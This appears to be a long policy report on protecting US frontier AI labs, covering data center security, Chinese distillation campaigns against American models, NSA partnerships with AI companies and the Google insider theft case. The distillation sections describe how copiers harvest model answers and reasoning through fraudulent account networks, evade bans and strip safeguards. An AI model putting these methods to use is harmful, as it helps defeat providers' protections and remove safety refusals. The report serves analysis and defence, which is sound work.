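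It is also unclear who would check a commercial site. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site manager certifies its protected rooms, whereas the government accredits rooms that hold government secrets. A company executive may be under pressure to approve the rooms so that a training run can start. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

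Another section of the Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, gives the government a reason to care about these sites. It recommends agreements that would give the Defense Department priority access to private computing in a national emergency. The military might then have to run sensitive work in data centers that were never designed to keep out a foreign state, and it would be too late to rebuild them.

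## Copying of American models through distillation

In distillation, a copier trains a model on answers it gets from another model as a customer, so sealed rooms and slow connections do not prevent it. The Action Plan does not mention distillation, although its warning about hackers, insiders "and others" is broad enough to cover it. In June 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, in which "malicious distillation attacks" are the only threat named in the clause on helping companies secure their AI.

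Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, who later helped write the plan, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

### How distillation works

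Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It could go about it like this:

1. It gets access to a strong American model, either openly or through false accounts.
2. It sends the model thousands of broken programs and asks it to repair each one and explain the repair.
3. It keeps the good answers. This is easy with code, because the company can run each repaired program and see if it works.
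4. It trains its own model on the questions and the saved answers. If its model gave the next word of a saved answer a 10 percent chance, training adjusts the weights so that the chance is slightly higher next time. After millions of words, the model answers much more like the American one.
5. It tests the result, finds the weak spots and goes back with more questions.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a case of distillation in November 2024. According to a Reuters review in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model to produce 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This was open academic work, and the dataset was tiny by the field's standards.

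A developer can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek accounts that asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can have its model attempt a problem many times and use the grades to reward the better attempts, without paying people to grade them.

Written reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because the model trained on it learns a method as well as an answer. Many models work through hard problems in writing before answering, and developers often hide this reasoning from users. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

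### What distillation can transfer

A thief who steals a model's weights has the entire model, including skills the thief doesn't know about. A distiller gets only the skills that its questions bring out, usually in a weaker form. It also needs a decent model to start from, chips to train it on, and engineers who can tell good training data from bad. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. Such a model may be enough for a factory that wants a cheap assistant for one job.

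A State Department cable quoted by GMA News described distilled products that seem comparable to the original "on select benchmarks" but do not match its overall performance. Benchmark scores can therefore exaggerate how much a distiller has gained.

Safeguards may not carry over to distilled models either. Someone collecting answers about coding has little reason to collect the model's refusals to help with biological weapons, and Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep such protections. The cable accused distillers of deliberately removing them. Another Reuters review, carried by MyJoyOnline and covering more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had trained defense systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

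A limit on outgoing data would slow a theft of model weights, but it is useless against distillation. If 16 million answers averaged 1,000 words each, they would fill about 96 gigabytes, a twentieth of the size of a 2-terabyte model. The company also sends out those answers itself, as part of the service it sells.

### How distillation became a priority

In February 2026, American companies began to publicize attempts to distill their models. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models, including through "new, obfuscated methods". Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

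Anthropic gave the most detail. On February 23 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' questions with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The three campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account, a number that a busy programmer might reach in a month.

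Developers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of slightly different versions from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Shared payment details and coordinated timing are also suspicious. Anthropic built software to spot these patterns and used it to detect MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

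Identifying who is behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its findings but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the disclosure to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. Fortune (2026) reported on the debate over how to distinguish such campaigns from standard industry practice.

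In an April 23 White House memorandum called NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS News (2026). The memorandum did not name any companies. Kratsios promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes the memorandum as the first major US response to the industry's complaints.

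NSPM-11 was issued six weeks later and gives no reason for singling out distillation. The companies' disclosures were probably a major reason. They could count false accounts and publish the totals, whereas a company that suspects an employee of selling secrets has good reasons to keep quiet. Concern was also growing about AI that helps build better AI. Three days before the memorandum, CNAS (2026) argued that each new generation of American models lets Chinese distillers secure further gains, just as AI may be about to speed up its own development.

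### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI made the accusation much more specific. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges. The details about Z.AI below come partly from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

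| Company | Period given | American models | Its own models | Skills it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | R1, V3 | Legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | Software engineering, math |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Qwen | Software engineering, customer service |
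| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | M2 | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 series | Step 4 | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Not named | Reasoning |

The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations" that resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

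The agencies' account is unusually specific, but they published little that an outsider could check. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns, and Stan points out that awareness is a much weaker charge than direction.

Some of the details are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion, but the American models' release dates still fall outside the agencies' own period. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models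 on Moonshot's list. That list includes one Google image model twice, the second time under its nickname, Nano Banana, as well as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic had reported, but they are a reason to be careful with the lists.

The agencies gave American AI companies three recommendations. One was to watch for suspicious accounts, such as a new account that immediately uses everything its subscription allows. Another was to share intelligence with cloud companies and resellers, because each company sees only part of a campaign.

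The remaining recommendation, to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, is more contentious. A company might include less reasoning, or give a different but correct route to the same answer, to make the data less useful for training. The agencies advised against telling suspects, who could then switch accounts, but wanted companies to inform safety researchers. Stan objects that honest customers under suspicion would also get worse answers and have no way to know. The risk is real, because a bank that sends a million similar questions about loan applications could look much like a distiller.

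### How much distillation explains

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is not in itself illegal, and nobody in the dispute objects to it as such. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. A distiller may therefore break a contract without breaking a law, although using false accounts could affect whether the conduct is legal.

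US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official familiar with the talks said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, Stan reported. The American companies are also in an awkward position because, as CyberScoop notes, authors, artists and media organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

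The bigger disagreement is about how much distillation has helped. The official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The advisory likewise calls it the "core" of the six companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

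The amount of copied data doesn't show how much a model gained from distillation. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3's main training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of answers from American models would add less than 0.1 percent. But main training mostly gives a model general knowledge. Much of its skill at reasoning or coding comes from a far smaller set of examples later in training, where good answers from a stronger model could matter a great deal.

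A fair test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without. Only the Chinese companies could do that for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason. The claim that it is one factor is easier to defend, though people close to the Chinese companies might well play down its role.

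Even successful distillers may remain dependent on the companies they copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese government seems less worried. It encourages distillation in official documents as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but those documents contain no instruction to distill American models.

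### Sanctions, chips and shared warnings

The government's response has so far done more to assign blame than to protect the companies. By February, Anthropic was already detecting suspicious patterns, sharing technical clues with other developers and working on ways to make its answers less useful for distillation. The government's September advice recommended much the same measures. It was probably more useful to cloud companies and resellers, which may never have looked for customers who were distilling models.

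If the agencies are right, the campaigns continued after the companies and the White House had warned about them. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16, and Z.AI of collecting answers from GPT-5.5 at around the same time.

Better information sharing could help, because a reseller network that one developer bans can move its customers to another developer's model the same day. However, SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. The AI-ISAC that the Action Plan called for might have organized it, but there is little sign that it was operating. The NSA's partnerships under NSPM-11 are another possible channel.

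Public blame can at least be a first step toward penalties. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the bill would require assessments of distillation campaigns, publicly list those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. By July, senior US officials were openly threatening investigations and sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry issued a formal reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It is unclear whether any sanctions followed. Uren (2026) had doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the April plan would frighten Chinese labs. Sanctions would presumably worry Alibaba, which operates worldwide, more than a small company that sells mainly in China.

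Export rules are the other main tool. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that NSTM-4 needs further measures on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Anthropic also links the two, because large-scale distillation requires chips. Washington announced further limits on China's access to chips on November 16, though distillation may not have been the reason. Tighter limits would slow the distillers' own training but also make the answers of American models more attractive to them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can use the result of a single expensive query repeatedly.

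## The National Security Agency's partnerships with AI companies

Section 4(c) of the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 is the closest follow-up to the Action Plan's clause on protecting AI companies. In that single paragraph, the White House gave four parts of the government 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" and help them secure America's most advanced AI.

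The rest of the memorandum is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Agencies must speed up their purchases of the best models, and the Defense Department must update its policy on autonomous weapons. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the White House paired this push with protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The White House also wanted a reserve of outside AI experts on call to the government. It promised a classified annex by September 3, which may contain further instructions on protecting companies that are not in the public text.

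### How section 4(c) differs from the 2025 clause

| | Action Plan clause, July 2025 | NSPM-11 section 4(c), June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Recommendation | President's instruction to agencies |
| Lead agencies | Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI, other intelligence agencies | Defense Department, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, NSA |
| Threats named | Hackers, insiders "and others" | Malicious distillation |
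| Kinds of help listed | None | Six, all optional |
| Deadline | None | October 3, 2026 |
| Duties for companies | None | None |

The instruction is firmer than the clause because it has a date and names an office, the NSA's AI Security Center, through which the NSA must work. The sentence is ambiguous about whether the other three must also go through the center. The list of help begins with "may include", so agencies could choose one item and ignore the rest. The White House set no minimum number of partnerships and asked for no report on them. Elsewhere in the memorandum, it does require a written explanation within 30 days from any agency that keeps a contract with a company in breach of the policy.

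Companies can still refuse. The law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, puts "willing" in quotation marks. The word matters because a company with weak security can stay out if it doesn't want to hear about its weaknesses.

The list of leaders includes neither Homeland Security nor CAISI. Homeland Security did receive the memorandum and has a role in other sections. The memorandum doesn't mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI, isn't among the recipients. The FBI's director received it, but section 4(c) gives the bureau no specific role, even though the FBI would investigate a spy inside an AI company.

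The argument for having the NSA lead is that it has the qualified staff. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the best models and cope with a sudden crisis in encryption. The NSA also collects much of the intelligence a company would want. CISA, by contrast, had lost many of its staff, and CAISI kept losing its directors.

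This arrangement has drawbacks, though. CAISI already had agreements with five developers, and CISA normally helps private organizations, often in public, whereas the NSA normally works in secret. Four leading bodies are also a lot for a company to deal with, and the White House asked them to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable".

### What each kind of help would mean

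Threat intelligence, such as a warning that a foreign service is trying to bribe an engineer, is the hardest help for companies to get elsewhere. But section 4(c) doesn't address the security clearances that company staff would need to hear the details, and it doesn't require the NSA to pass on any particular warning. Since 2015, US intelligence agencies have had a duty to warn people of plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty doesn't cover theft.

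In a red-team exercise, friendly specialists attack a system to find its weak points. NSA staff might spend a month posing as a foreign intelligence service and trying to get a copy of a company's weights, first with fake emails to employees and then through a supplier, while the company's team tries to spot them. This would test what the published accounts of CAISI's 2025 work leave out. However, the memorandum's phrase "joint AI red-team exercises" might only mean attacks on the models themselves, such as tricking one into ignoring its safeguards. In that case, the NSA would largely be repeating CAISI's work.

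The government can sometimes help companies vet candidates by identifying former employers that were fronts for foreign spies, which a company usually can't detect by checking references and criminal records. It could give companies a list of suspicious employers or, going much further, run employees' names through classified databases. Database checks raise hard questions about fairness because people might lose their jobs over a secret file that even their employer can't read. Many of the best AI researchers come from abroad, and a company that treated everyone with relatives in China as a suspect would lose talented people and might break discrimination law.

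Section 4(c) sets no limits on the vetting. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to civil liberties. EPIC was writing about the government's use of AI, but the complaint seems at least as apt when intelligence agencies help screen private employees.

Joint research is for security problems that companies can't solve alone. One candidate is the amount of software at an AI company. According to IFP, the think tank that proposed Special Compute Zones, leading labs can have billions of lines of code, and an intruder may need only one flaw. IFP wants NSA specialists and CISA to develop rigorous ways of analyzing that code, including the outside software it relies on, and then give the methods to AI companies and large cloud providers. Because this work would help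 every lab, no single lab has much reason to pay for it.

The agencies could also advise on guards, locks and networks at data centers, or warn an owner about a particular brand of power equipment. The Energy Department is well placed to do this because its laboratories have guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades. Any willing company is eligible, so owners who rent space to AI developers could also take part, as Egan of CNAS had asked in 2025.

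The last item is technical support like that given to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center gives those companies free services, including scans for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and a filter that blocks known malicious websites. If an engineer clicks on a link in a fake email, the filter may stop the connection. A younger AI company might need such a basic filter, though Google hardly does. Companies normally need some tie to defense work to get these services, so the offer would matter most to AI developers that have none.

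### The center's earlier work

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, less than three years before Trump signed the memorandum. After retiring, he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The center is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, so it had industry contacts from the start.

Much of the early public work of the NSA's AI Security Center consisted of written guidance. In April 2024 the center, together with CISA, the FBI and several allied governments, advised organizations on deploying AI securely. Its recommendations included keeping model weights in an isolated part of the network. The advice was good, but the document was mainly for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, and it contained nothing that frontier developers couldn't have found out themselves.

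Some members of Congress wanted the NSA's center to do much more. In June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill would have required the center to write a playbook for protecting the most advanced AI from theft by foreign states, and to consider at what point the government should become heavily involved in developing or overseeing such systems. No finished playbook appears to be public. This is unfortunate, because a company deciding whether to become a partner would learn a good deal from knowing what the NSA considers adequate protection.

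AI companies have meanwhile been hiring former intelligence officers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, a November article in The Next Web, reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA. In the article, the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Former officers know how foreign services recruit people, but they generally stop seeing new intelligence when they leave the government, so companies that hire them still need a contact at the NSA.

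### The reported pause in cryptography research

Details of the NSA's dealings with AI companies first emerged in December 2026, during a dispute over encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product may be practically impossible. Anyone who found a shortcut might be able to read private messages or forge a bank's software updates.

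Most of this paragraph and the next relies on unnamed sources. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in private talks, which began in the summer, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics needed to break encryption. They had not done so, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption itself.

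A Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), went further. Two people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had effectively stopped in November, they said, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The two also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

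- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported OpenAI's restraint, The New York Times then reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios and Reuters added their accounts on December 6. The four outlets may well have relied on some of the same sources, so their reports may not be independent confirmations.

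Some of the NSA's work with AI companies is public. On December 2 the NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important encryption method was weaker than people had believed. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement. VandeHei reports that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet, and that the companies saw no immediate threat. The companies also said they had restricted what their models would do in this area, both for customers and internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when."

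Altman's remark is the best public evidence that the government, not only the companies, was setting limits, but it doesn't confirm that the NSA asked for a pause.

### Whether a pause is a sensible way to prevent theft

If the reports are right, the NSA was trying to keep a mathematical shortcut secret by preventing anyone from discovering it. Like a training method, such a shortcut might fit in an email, so limits on outgoing data would not stop its theft. No AI company can yet be confident of keeping something that small from a determined foreign state, so delaying the discovery until banks and governments have changed their encryption may be the only reliable protection.

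One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the delay and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this one field. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort was bound to fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research.

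That is a stronger reason to oppose a permanent restriction than a short one. A pause of a few months could be valuable if organizations use it to replace weak encryption, and Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla were speeding up their own replacements. But AI researchers could also check whether the replacements are sound, and stopping them from looking for flaws would prevent some of that checking. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts think controls on the research would harm national security.

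The clearance rule would be especially awkward for AI companies because they employ foreign experts around the world. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or limit the research to American staff. Reuters describes such a rule as potentially the strictest US limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

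The NSA also has mixed motives, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A weakness that only the NSA knows about is useful for spying, and a company that fixes it makes spying harder. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws or keep them for its own use. It's unclear whether that procedure would apply to a mathematical discovery by a private company, which a company giving the NSA a first look at its findings would reasonably want to know.

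### The NSA's December statement

The NSA answered on December 8 in a statement to Axios, quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs to defend against this and "advancing research that improves national security". It added that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports".

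The statement is the clearest public evidence that the NSA is doing what section 4(c) asked for. It also describes the threat more broadly than the memorandum did, because "people" covers the bribery and manipulation that the White House left out in June. But neither Lotz nor The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), which carried Reuters' account, reports who the partners are, what kinds of help are involved or when the work began, so some of the collaboration could be older than the memorandum.

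The statement is a narrow denial. An agency could ask three companies to stop one kind of mathematics and still believe that it wasn't slowing down technology in general. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The Straits Times adds that the agency did not immediately respond to a request for further comment. The NSA has therefore neither confirmed nor clearly denied the reported pause.

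The September advisory on distillation shows that the NSA shares some threat intelligence, at least publicly. There is no comparable public evidence of vetting, joint research or exercises against a company's network. Secrecy is a plausible explanation, since neither side would want foreign spies to know which labs had failed an NSA exercise, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how active the program is.

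The dispute may have revealed that the NSA, which offers AI companies voluntary help, also has a say in when they can release their products. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls the cooperation on encryption smart.

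### Partners who can lose their contracts

NSPM-11 contains the same tension. Section 3(b) orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policy, and it covers subcontractors too. The policy requires rigorous security and bans AI that a supplier can switch off, and it also forbids building in ideological bias.

The background was a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations) describes the dispute. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the department declared the company a supply-chain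 risk and turned to other vendors.

If a developer invites the NSA to attack its network and the exercise goes badly two years in a row, the company has acted responsibly but has also given the government a record of poor security. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence lead the partnerships and also direct the ending of contracts. Section 4(c) contains no promise that what a company reveals as a partner will stay out of decisions about it as a supplier, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to skip the exercise.

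Section 3(b) softens this a little by letting agencies grant exceptions for up to a year, for listed reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. A partnership also does not have to be a contract, so a company that lost its government business could in principle still get warnings.

There is some evidence that companies keep talking to the NSA anyway. According to VandeHei, Anthropic was among the companies that told the agency about their progress on encryption, in the same year that it was fighting the Defense Department. That's encouraging, but encryption is an unusual case because every AI company depends on it, and none would want officials to learn about a dangerous discovery from someone else. A theft of model weights is much more embarrassing to admit and much easier to hide. If the reports are right, the companies' disclosures also led to a pause in their research, and the next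 company with an awkward discovery will probably take that into account.

Aviation has a good solution to a similar problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report in time. The system works partly because NASA doesn't punish pilots. The White House could copy this by promising that agencies won't use information from a security partnership to end a contract, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. This wouldn't require a new law, though a law would make the promise more believable.

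Nguyen sees the partnerships as part of a bargain. The government depends on models that it can't build, so it offers companies lucrative contracts and help with security. It also keeps several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable, and it can threaten to end the contracts. This account of how the government gains leverage is convincing, but it suggests a weakness in the partnerships' design. If security help is a reward, it may go to companies the government favors, yet China would harm the country just as much by stealing the best model of a company that had quarreled with the Defense Department.

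Michael Horowitz, a former defense official and the other author, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He mainly doubts whether anyone will trust this administration to carry out a policy built on accountability and the rule of law. He also asks how the United States gains from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. Horowitz and Nguyen both want Congress involved. Nguyen wants the memorandum's main elements written into law, with money for staff, computing and independent testing, so that companies could rely on them.

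The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already damaged trust. In July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for a middle option. A working partnership with the NSA could be part of that option, because officials with a security concern would have people to talk to before they turned to export controls.

### Whether protection should stay voluntary

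Many specialists doubt that voluntary help is enough. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) evidently did not think NSPM-11 was sufficient. The legal journal Just Security published their *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* on November 30, almost two months after the deadline in section 4(c). Its central claim is that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI labs as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

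Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that strong security would cost a company $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a major theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the security is worth only $200 million a year to it, so it will sensibly decline. If the same theft would cost the country as a whole $20 billion, the security is worth $2 billion a year to the country. IFP (2025) described this market failure in its submission for the Action Plan.

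In this example, the government could pay part of the company's security costs instead of forcing it to act, and the free help in section 4(c) is a small step in that direction. If NSA research, advice and equipment lowered the company's cost from $500 million to $150 million, the company would choose strong security on its own. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the NSA would have to offer much more than occasional warnings to cut costs that much.

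According to an August 2025 essay in War on the Rocks, supporters of a light touch think companies already have strong reasons to be careful, since they don't want China to win or their own technology to cause a disaster. The essay countered, much like IST, that secure data centers take years to build, so a company that waits until it feels the danger will act too late.

RAND looked for practical models in seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. It warned that overly strict rules could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm US competitiveness. Nuclear power plants must regularly defend themselves against mock attackers while a federal regulator that can act on the results observes. By contrast, the main federal security program for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress failed to renew it.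 One advantage of a voluntary partnership is that it doesn't expire on a fixed date, whereas compulsory rules depend on continued support in Congress.

CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* notes that companies have been asking for the government's help. Cooperation can bring in warnings that rules can't easily produce. A regulator can make a company install better locks, but it can't order employees to report a vague suspicion about a new colleague, which they will do only if they expect help.

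The government could also reorganize its side of the partnerships. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion center. Fusion centers generally bring together analysts from several agencies so that each can see what the others know. For AI companies, this could make up for the absence of Homeland Security, CAISI and the FBI from section 4(c), since a company would no longer have to guess which agency had the information it needed.

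The two approaches can coexist. Warnings, exercises and research work best when companies want them, but a few duties could be compulsory without slowing anyone's research. The most obvious is reporting a theft. Under section 4(c), even a partner company doesn't have to tell the NSA that someone has copied its model.

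## Insider threats and the cases that tested the policy

The Action Plan listed insiders among the threats to AI companies but set up no program to deal with them, so a developer doing only commercial work decides for itself how closely to watch its staff. The best evidence of how that works comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied company secrets for about a year while planning a business in China.

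### How Ding took Google's files

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on clustering, the technology that makes thousands of AI chips work together on one task. The Wire China, a business news outlet that followed the trial, describes him as a mid-level engineer. His job gave him access to a lot of confidential material on the company's intranet.

The stolen files described Google's AI infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs of Google's own AI chips, details of its systems built on graphics chips, the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. It lists no model weights, so Ding took know-how rather than a finished model.

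Ding copied text and screenshots from the intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. The Wire China dates the first batch, of 129 files, to May 21, 2022. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which soon offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,000 a month. He eventually uploaded more than 1,200 documents totaling over 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets.

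In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he got into a Chinese start-up program with a fake reference, using an email account he had opened in the name of a Google vice president. On stage in Beijing in November 2023, while still a Google employee, he showed investors a slide about replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform.

### What Google missed

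Google had several chances to catch him, according to the trial testimony:

| Warning sign | What happened |
|---|---|
| Repeated uploads to a personal account | Copying through the Notes app removed the author names and folder details that Google's software looked for |
| A badge in use in California while the laptop was in China | Ding had asked his intern to swipe his badge, and Google did not spot the mismatch |
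| 66 uploaded files that Google's security team noticed in early December 2023 | An investigator called Ding, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case |
| The presentation in Beijing | Someone outside Google told the company about a month later |

About 19 months passed between the first uploads and that tip. Google noticed the 66 files by itself but misjudged them as a sign that Ding might be about to leave and poach colleagues. It learned the scale of the theft only after the tip prompted it to check his laptop's activity. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore overstates Google's role when it credits the company with detecting the theft.

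Google was already logging about 3 trillion data points a day about its staff, and its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded 6 million events a day. If a program wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of those events, investigators would face 600 false alarms a day. More monitoring would not solve this problem. Google would have done better to combine a few strong signals, such as an employee's badge and laptop being used on different continents.

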